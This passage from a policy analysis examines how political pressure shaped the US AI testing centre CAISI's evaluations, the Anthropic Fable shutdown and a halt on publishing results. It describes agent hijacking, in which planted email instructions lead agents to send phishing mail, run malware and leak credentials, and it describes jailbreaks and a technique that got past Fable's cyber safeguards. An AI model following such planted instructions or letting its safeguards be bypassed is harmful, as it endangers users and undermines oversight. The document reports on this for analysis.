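The refocusing affects the risk of future reprisals partly by changing which tests CAISI runs. A finding that a popular American model discriminates against some group of users would probably cause a serious row in Washington, but CAISI has to run the test before it can publish the result. If there is a 2% chance that it runs such a test in a given year, the chance of a reprisal over one is at most 2% a year, even if publication would make a reprisal certain. A forecast based only on how angry people would be might therefore rank this finding too high. Not running the test also rules out a leak, whereas a withheld finding could still get out through a draft or the few people who have read it.

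The same applies to findings about misinformation and about how well developers label what their models generate. Both kinds of findings are still possible. The ARIA pilot's dietary rules, which stood in for harmful bias, suggest that staff elsewhere in NIST could study a version of these questions in neutral language. Wired reported in March that it was uncertain whether the new wording would change much of what researchers did. But a scientist who wants to publish a result explicitly about race or false news now has to explain why it is part of the job.

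By contrast, the administration took up political slant as a cause of its own. Trump's procurement order made neutrality a condition of federal contracts but gave CAISI no role in checking it. The White House budget office writes the guidance, and a company can comply by disclosing its instructions to the model, its specifications or its own evaluations. A government test showing that a model leans left would presumably have pleased the White House. A test showing that a model leans right, or that a friendly company's model failed the standard, would have been awkward, but nobody had asked CAISI to run either kind.

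Deception and loss of control are the least settled topics. Under Biden, the institute's work included determining whether advanced models could become deceptive. Lutnick left deception out of the "demonstrable" risks he named for CAISI, but seven weeks later the action plan named CAISI among the bodies that should prioritize research on keeping AI under human control. A tester who finds an American model deceiving its evaluators can therefore cite the action plan to justify the work, while a superior who does not want to publish it can cite Lutnick's statement and call the risk speculative.

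## Evaluations of Chinese models, the findings Washington welcomed

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study China's leading models and publish the results. The centre released its first evaluation on 30 September and at least four more before August 2026. The first delighted the Commerce secretary, but some of the later ones showed Chinese models closer behind American ones than his department tended to claim. Those later evaluations help test whether a government body puts itself in danger by finding that its country is losing a lead.

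### DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models, with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It tested them on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some of them private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also matched DeepSeek's best model across 13 benchmarks at an average of 35% less, even though price was supposed to be DeepSeek's advantage.

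The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

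"The report is clear that American AI dominates," Lutnick said, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". He credited Trump's action plan for the evaluation. In Congress, Republican Darin LaHood hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Some press coverage went further than NIST. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* reported that the American models won every test.

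The sharpest critic was Hartford, a developer of uncensored open models who therefore had a stake in the argument. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He pointed out that CAISI had found no backdoors or spyware in the models, though its mandate included looking for them. He also accused it of conflating the risks of DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' data to China, with those of a copy of the model on a user's own computer, which sends nothing.

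Some of his other complaints are weaker. He objected that CAISI had left out other open models, but it included gpt-oss, which is open. He had a better point about the omission of older American models, which might have shown whether DeepSeek's weak refusals were peculiar to Chinese developers or normal for a company that had spent little on safety training. He was also right that CAISI tested for only one government's propaganda. These omissions don't make the published numbers wrong, but they do mean the numbers could not support every conclusion Lutnick drew from them.

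### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

In December 2025 CAISI published a shorter evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. CAISI judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's models. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi scored 40.0 and GPT-5 scored 73.5. Kimi beat GPT-5 by 93.1 to 91.8 on one set of school-level competition mathematics, but the set has 58 problems, so the difference was less than one problem and too small to cause concern.

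Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of official Chinese talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, but with only 7% when it asked in English. The evaluations of Chinese models that CAISI published between May and July 2026 include no such test. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Department that "these results are no longer being published" and said CAISI should keep studying how Chinese models manipulate their answers (Khanna, 2026). The omission is odd because the results were among the most likely to please the White House. The reason may be that low agreement in English makes a weaker headline, but that is only a guess.

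The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, put a figure on the American lead. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and performed much like GPT-5. To get there, it borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the probability of success depends only on the difference between them:

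p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI then rescales ability so that every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. To convert a score into a lag, CAISI looks for the date when the American frontier was at the same level.

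V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare, reversing the September result on cost. V4 Pro's cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model both good enough and cheap enough for a fair comparison. CAISI included the result among its key findings, only seven months after Lutnick's announcement.

*Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) traced most of the gap between V4 Pro and the American models to three of the nine benchmarks. The first was a hacking test, for which CAISI ran V4 Pro on only a sample of the tasks and estimated the rest. The second was a private software test, and the third was a set of abstract puzzles that CAISI scored differently from the public leaderboard. V4 Pro was close to the American models on nearly everything else and beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests.

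CAISI's weighting makes this objection stronger. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five subjects, then split each subject's weight equally among its benchmarks. The hacking test and the puzzles were each the only benchmark in their subject, and the private software test was one of two. Among the nine benchmarks, those three would therefore carry half the total weight, compared with a third if all nine were weighted equally.

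There are two good answers to this criticism. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have chosen them because DeepSeek did badly on them. And two of the three disputed benchmarks were the ones CAISI considered uncontaminated, meaning that developers were unlikely to have trained on the questions. A model that does well on public tests and badly on unseen ones may have been trained on the public questions. Neither answer addresses Brand and Lambert's other complaint, that CAISI ran the coding tests with a basic setup instead of the tools the models were trained to use. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones in practice than Lambert does.

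CAISI also made DeepSeek sound more boastful than it was. It contrasted its own estimate of an eight-month lag with DeepSeek's benchmark data, which it read as putting V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. But CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper.

### Choosing the comparison

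By July 2026 CAISI was explaining its methods in more detail, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) runs to 21 pages. It contains the best results CAISI had published for a Chinese model. GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, on overall capability, and Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on cyber tasks. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, but an automated system that kept devising new attacks succeeded sooner against it than against closed American models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to build a working attack when CAISI presented this as an ordinary task. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models.

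Those results depend on which safeguards were switched on. Developers such as OpenAI add system-level safeguards to their models, such as filters that block dangerous requests. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without these filters, to measure the most they could do. For the hijacking and misuse tests, it used the American models with the filters the public gets, but ran the Chinese models without adding any. CAISI reasoned that someone who downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it privately gets no such filters.

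Each choice is defensible, and each makes American models look better. The first shows them at a strength that ordinary customers cannot buy. The second compares finished American products with GLM-5.2 alone, though a careful company would add its own filters. CAISI acknowledged that Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards. A criminal would remove even the refusals that Z.ai trained into the model, which is why CAISI calls its misuse results a lower bound. Its figures therefore overstate the risk of misuse when a careful company runs the model and understate it when a criminal does.

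CAISI does not seem to have rigged the tests against Z.ai. It used the company's own mathematics prompt (scores were 5–10% lower without it) and checked its setup by reproducing some of the company's published results.

The next evaluation was harder to check. On 23 July CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published a joint test of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released a week earlier. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The leading American models did so on an average of 20 of 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared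 with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The institutes did not name the American models, which averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the best American score on the same benchmark was 57%, and the publicly available GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored 41% and 38%. The two sets of scores are not perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other. But Kimi K3 would have looked only a little behind the models that most people could use, whereas it looked far behind the unnamed ones.

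A security agency has good reason to compare a new Chinese model with the strongest American one, released or not. But that comparison could also let officials soften an unwelcome result without suppressing it. If a Chinese model caught up with every public American model, CAISI could truthfully report that it trailed an unreleased one.

### The British finding and its reception

Also in July, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public analysis of how far open models trail closed ones in cyber skills. It put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models four months older. In the same simulated company network that the institutes used for Kimi K3, it performed like one almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by five months on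 the short tasks, but in the network it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models even then, so the overall estimate slightly understates DeepSeek's lag.

AISI saw the gap as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download today's best hacking tools, without safeguards. It cautioned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump closed ones had made in April 2026. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it hadn't tuned its setup for them. The difference in cost was another warning, as a long run in the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

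Other estimates from 2026 fall in a similar range. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 below are the intervals between release dates.

| Source | What it compared | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, quoted by CFR | V4 and the leading models | 3 to 6 months |
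| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |

There is no known American complaint about AISI's finding, though officials may have complained in private. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) covered it on 9 August as a story about the benefits and dangers of open models. AISI had also presented it as a comparison of open and closed models, so readers had to notice for themselves that both open models were Chinese and the closed ones American. CAISI had reported the same four-month gap in cyber skills for GLM-5.2, so an American official who attacked the British figure would also have been attacking his own government's. In September the White House asked American companies to hold new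 models back from AISI for a time, but that dispute was about which government reviewed them first.

By then Washington faced a more alarming Chinese model, Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten leading American models in front-end coding, and that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six- to twelve-month lead.

### Who can use a shrinking lead

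The argument that such findings are dangerous starts with Lutnick, who told the country that American AI dominated and who runs the department that decides what CAISI publishes. Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026), an opinion article, observed in July that his department still maintained that America was ahead. A CAISI report that the two countries were tied would contradict him and make people ask why export controls on advanced chips had not held China back. Analysts said in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* that Kimi K3 had already shown the limits of those controls.

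But powerful people in Washington said much the same thing in public that summer, and found it useful. The day after K3's release, White House adviser David Sacks warned that America was in danger of losing the race and argued for a hands-off approach to regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Republican senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the intelligence committee, used Chinese progress to press a different case, writing to Lutnick on 29 July about "alarming gaps" and American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models (Cotton, 2026). According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026), lobbyists wanted open models treated as a security threat, and White House officials said Moonshot had built K3 by distillation, training it on the outputs of Anthropic's most powerful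 model.

The accusation of theft is especially convenient because it lets an official accept a high Chinese score without conceding that America has lost its research edge. It can also account for a low score. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why K3 was so poor at cyberattacks.

Some people who say that China is catching up believe it for bad reasons. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi thought K3 was at least four months behind and probably six. He complained that people use the claim that China is catching up to oppose all regulation, and that some conclude America should sell China more chips. His complaint supports the case that this finding is safe to publish, since many factions want to quote it and would defend it. The same factions can also use evidence that Chinese models are weak. LaHood used DeepSeek's poor security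 to argue for a ban, and others used K3's strength to argue for restrictions on open models.

The claim that bad news about the American lead brings CAISI more money is less well supported. The administration's 2027 budget request does include extra money for publishing evaluations, but officials would have drawn it up before the GLM-5.2 and K3 results. The request shows only that they liked CAISI's earlier work.

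Chris Fall's unexplained resignation that summer is a possible counterexample, but nothing public connects it to GLM-5.2, and the Commerce Department later hosted the report on NIST's website. The chance that CAISI would lose a director, money or the right to publish over a published finding of a narrowing gap is probably no more than one in twenty. For a finding of full parity it might be one in ten, mainly because Lutnick has personally vouched for the opposite.

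A finding that a Chinese model was safer than an American one would be riskier. Sacks could not use it to argue against regulation, because the obvious remedy would be to make American developers improve their safeguards. It would not help Cotton or LaHood either, and it would embarrass a particular company, which could complain to the White House. The Chinese government and critics of the American companies would be the likely users of the finding. CAISI's hijacking result for GLM-5.2 came closest to this, but the closed American models still resisted hijacking for longer. CAISI would be more likely to retest the American model with stronger filters, or withhold the result, than to publish it without qualification. If it did publish the result that way, the chance of a reprisal might be one in five.

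## The director removed over his ties to Anthropic, April 2026

A company that CAISI embarrasses can complain to the White House, but officials listen to some companies more than others. In early 2026 Anthropic was on worse terms with the administration than any other leading American developer. In April CAISI's new director was removed, apparently because he had worked at Anthropic. In June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models over a reported flaw in their safeguards, and CAISI's testers helped decide when the models could return.

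### The quarrel with Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to accept contracts that let it use their models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused to agree without exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which bars defence contractors from using its models in government contracts, and Anthropic challenged the label in court (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

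The administration's dislike of Anthropic predated the contract. In *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*, Kahn (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly called Trump "a feudal warlord". Kahn also notes that the company had hired several of Biden's AI officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording, and its president, Greg Brockman, became the largest donor to a pro-Trump political fund.

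By April the administration also needed Anthropic. The company's Mythos Preview model was so good at hacking that only about 40 organisations had access, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using it. On 17 April Fortune (2026) reported that the White House chief of staff was about to meet Amodei.

### Two accounts of Collin Burns

That same month the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to run CAISI. He was out in less than a week. According to MeriTalk's summary of the Washington Post's account, he had to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic.

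The Commerce Department gave a different account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department selected someone else while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. The new choice was Chris Fall, a neuroscientist by training who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

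The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In both, the department chose Burns and then replaced him within days. They differ on whether he had started the job, and the department's version gives no reason for the change. The department could have chosen another candidate during onboarding because the White House told it to. Mitchell's article was corrected after an earlier version said Burns was leaving CAISI, so someone evidently cared whether he was described as a fired director or a dropped candidate.

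The Post's explanation is more convincing. The department presumably knew where Burns had worked when it chose him, and his qualifications can't have changed in a few days. If the White House only later noticed who his last employer was, that would explain both the reversal and its speed. There is perhaps a five-in-six chance that his Anthropic connection was the main reason.

The main difficulty is that the White House was repairing its relationship with Anthropic at the time. A week after Fall's appointment, Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) described an administration "inching toward" welcoming the company back. But Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that one group of officials was phasing out Anthropic's models over six months while another was trying to get them into more agencies. An official could also want to use Anthropic's models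 without wanting a former employee of the company to judge them.

Any government might reasonably hesitate to let someone who has just left a company test that company's products and those of its competitors. But the usual remedy is to keep the person out of decisions about the former employer, and Burns's time at OpenAI, which raised the same problem, did not draw the same objection.

His removal was not retaliation for a finding, because he had not been there long enough to produce one. It would be a borderline case if the White House had expected him to be lenient with Anthropic, but neither account includes such a fear. The removal may still affect findings. People who know how to test frontier models mostly learned it at the few companies that build them, so CAISI will keep hiring people who have worked for those companies. Anyone there who has worked at Anthropic now has a reason to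 avoid signing a favourable result about the company.

### The June shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the public, had filters that blocked requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5, for a small group of security partners, had fewer restrictions. Two days later Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, which had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He was worried that users could get around the safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

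On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reported that Amodei realised the controls meant taking the models offline and called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal.

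Amazon's researchers found the fault that prompted the order, and no one has shown that a government test also found it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how their prompts got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5.

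Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 100 security experts and technology executives made a similar argument in an open letter. As The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports, they wrote that Anthropic's models were good but not uniquely good at finding flaws, and that the ban took tools away from defenders.

The government's part in the testing is harder to establish. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention, but did not say which agency ran them, what they found or whether they came before the letter. It is also unclear whether Amazon acted on its own. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, officials may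 have commissioned the test in a loose sense, though a company still carried it out.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had received only verbal evidence. It added that the US government and AISI were among the testers who had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before release, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. By Anthropic's account, then, the known official tests before the order were favourable.

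Other explanations for the order involve no test. Some officials said Anthropic had failed to honour a 2 June executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of new models. Anthropic said it had explicit approval to release Fable. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) linked the controls to a suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with it. There is perhaps a one in ten chance that a CAISI result was a main reason for the order.

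### What CAISI did afterwards

CAISI mattered more to ending the shutdown. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick was with Trump at the G7 summit. Anthropic sent engineers to show that it had already dealt with the problem. The US official said that CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and that this prompted further fixes. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests.

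The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Anthropic announced that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards "and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is the company's own summary of a government test, and it favours the company. If accurate, it means that CAISI's researchers thought highly of the old safeguards, whose supposed weakness had led the Commerce secretary to shut the model down. That would be consistent with the demand for more fixes if they thought the safeguards were strong overall but wanted one hole closed.

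Nobody seems to have publicly attacked CAISI over this. Lutnick took credit for the outcome, saying that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). It helped that CAISI's head was a Trump appointee with no known connection to Anthropic, and that the NSA had also been involved. The same result would have been much easier to dismiss if Burns had still been director.

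### Fall's resignation

Fall resigned on 20 July, three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, mentioned the resignation alongside the shutdown and Anthropic's claim about CAISI's opinion, without saying that one had caused the other. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that the administration had given no reason.

A Commerce official gave Axios' *Scoop* (2026) a partial explanation, saying the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the new head of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Both statements may be true, but they don't fully fit the record. In April the department had introduced Fall as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, without suggesting that the appointment was temporary. When he left, no successor was ready, although the department expected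 to name one within weeks. Raman was still filling in that autumn.

The evidence that Fall was removed for clearing Anthropic is weak. The three-week interval is suggestive, but his own secretary had publicly endorsed the clearance. Trump had in effect endorsed it too, saying after the settlement that Amodei had "responded very responsibly", according to Jacobs in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. CAISI had also been tougher than Anthropic wanted. There is perhaps a one in fifteen chance that the clearance was the main reason he left.

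He may simply have had less to do. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV noted that the named participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI. This is weak evidence of a snub, since CAISI is part of the department and tests models rather than handling reports of flaws in other software. But CAISI had spent June at the centre of an argument about hacking that exploits such flaws, and had also received an order to stop publishing its results.

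Other offices were competing for influence over AI testing. Bessent had no formal responsibility for it, yet he was the official Amazon called. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, held his own technical meetings and thought the Treasury was too involved. A small centre with a temporary director can lose influence in such a contest without having offended anyone.

### How the company's name changes the reading

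Amazon's result was ambiguous. Amazon had found a way to make Fable look for weaknesses in code, which defenders do every day but which is also the first step of an attack. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist with whom Anthropic shared the report, told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask, while officials saw a breach of the safeguards. Readers can interpret such a result according to what they already think of the company.

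Administration officials also regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. A former White House deputy chief of staff pointed to the pronouns in her X profile and her hat supporting the Democrats. Officials had a fair reason to be cautious about her opinion, because Anthropic had chosen her to give it, but the reported objections did not address her reading of the research. Her case is the best evidence that officials might call a test biased if it cleared a company they disliked, though she had no government job to lose.

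A finding against such a company has the opposite effect. After Lutnick, who had reportedly been out of favour, signed the June letter, a senior administration official told Axios that he was "fixing a problem" and "doing a great job". When CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes, there were no reported complaints about either body from inside the administration. The company and its supporters would be the most likely to object, and they could sue or write open letters but could not easily remove a director.

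In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners because of the model's capabilities, and OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", as Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported. OpenAI received a request before release, whereas Anthropic received an order three days after releasing its model. The government also did not restrict GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model already on sale that, by Anthropic's account, could find the same flaws as Fable.

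Part of the difference may come from how the two companies behaved. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that he had refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Sacks also rejected any link to the earlier disputes, according to Tom's Hardware. The government also had a technical reason to treat the same flaw-finding differently in the two models, because bypassing Fable's filters might have given users access to much stronger abilities, while GPT-5.5 had no comparable abilities behind its filters. But the restriction on GPT-5.6 shows that officials were worried about cyberattacks in general, and that they would restrict even a company on friendly terms with the White House.

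If CAISI found a serious fault in a model from OpenAI, Google or xAI, the company could probably raise it quietly with officials who wanted the company to succeed, and they could settle the matter with a delay and a fix. CAISI would face real danger only if it published the fault and named the company before the company had an answer. No public case of that kind exists. The competition NIST held with Gray Swan doesn't show how a company would react, because every model failed and no developer had much reason to complain that the government had singled it out.

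The estimates below are judgements of the chance that CAISI would lose a director, funding or its right to publish because it published a result about one named American developer. The estimate for a fault in a favoured company's model rests on the least evidence.

| Result | Developer in open dispute with the White House | Developer on good terms with it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious fault, not yet fixed | About 1 in 50 | About 1 in 4 |
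| Serious fault, fixed before publication | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 20 |
| Strong safeguards or low risk | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 100 |

The 1 in 10 estimate would rise if the director or the lead tester had worked for the company, and fall if the NSA had reached the same conclusion. Anthropic has made the problem of ties to the company slightly worse. In the June settlement it promised the government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research, as well as staff to work alongside the evaluators. That should make the tests better, but anyone who dislikes a favourable result could cite the help as a reason to doubt it.

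Forecasters also have to predict whether a company will be in favor with the administration when the result comes out. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic went from a government-wide ban to a meeting at the White House, then to a forced shutdown and finally to praise from the president. CAISI could easily start testing a model while its developer was out of favor and finish after the developer and the administration had reconciled.

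## The order to stop publishing test results, June 2026

By the time CAISI's testers judged Anthropic's repaired safeguards in June 2026, officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The public learned the testers' opinion only from Anthropic. The reporting points more towards a fight over which part of the government should test AI than towards punishment for something the testers had found. Nobody has publicly named a result that set off the order.

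### Executive Order 14409

The halt followed an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, partly in response to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. An earlier draft gave agencies 90 days to test new models. Trump postponed signing it hours before the White House was due to announce it, CyberScoop reported in May. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), David Sacks had helped delay that draft and dropped his opposition once the testing period was cut to 30 days.

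The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), put the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA in charge. It gave them 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a testing process and a framework for developers.

The classified benchmarking process measures how capable a model is at cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and the military.

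The framework for developers is voluntary. A company can ask whether a model it is still building is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose which trusted partners get it early. The government can have the model for up to 30 days before those partners do. For a model released in stages, like Mythos Preview, this period would come before the first organisations received it. The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit, so a company could legally release a model against official advice.

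The order does not mention CAISI. It requires the three agencies to consult the Commerce Department, through the head of NIST, when they set up the process, but it does not require the NSA's director to consult Commerce about the threshold. The order's tests cover only cyber capabilities, so it does not affect CAISI's biological and chemical work. It does not forbid publishing unclassified results.

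The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing budgets and does not make clear which organisations should do the technical work. The agencies in charge may not have been ready. According to the Brennan Center, CISA had lost a third of its staff under Trump. The center also doubted that the Treasury had the expertise to lead.

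### From a deleted announcement to a halt

Security officials had wanted a larger role in AI testing for at least a month before the order. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office run by Sean Cairncross, met technology companies and trade groups to discuss Mythos Preview and similar models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that the office was discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of models used by federal, state and local governments.

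The office also proposed a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence. Commerce officials opposed it, and an insider described the dispute to the Washington Post as a "knife fight", according to MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports the security officials' argument that intelligence agencies, not civilian standards bodies, should examine models with such offensive abilities before release.

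On 5 May, CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The page with the announcement disappeared that Friday. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link showed an error message the following Monday and later redirected to CAISI's own site. Sources told Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with the order Trump was planning to sign.

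The Wall Street Journal reported the halt on 9 June, in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the new order. CAISI could keep testing models and working with other agencies. The Journal relied on anonymous sources, and nobody has published the instruction, so its date and exact wording are unknown. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross, but the article does not quote her as denying the halt.

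Officials also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of interagency meetings, according to Gold. On 5 June the president had issued a memorandum on AI and national security. Its section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not CAISI, according to the Journal.

### What CAISI had published

Some accounts of the halt overstated the loss. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) credited CAISI with a "public track record of more than forty evaluations". The number comes from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement that CAISI had to delete. NIST wrote there that CAISI had "completed" more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but did not claim that CAISI had published them.

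There are few public reports on particular models. The first row of the table comes from a NIST list of earlier news items.

| Date | Subject of the report | What it showed about American models |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | At least one joint test with AISI before a model's release | Results for the tested model |
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Comparison scores for four models |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Comparison scores, including GPT-5's |
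| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Comparison scores for OpenAI and Anthropic models |
| 17 July 2026, after the halt | GLM-5.2 | Comparison scores, including Mythos Preview's |
| 23 July 2026, after the halt | Kimi K3, jointly with AISI | Comparison scores for unnamed models |

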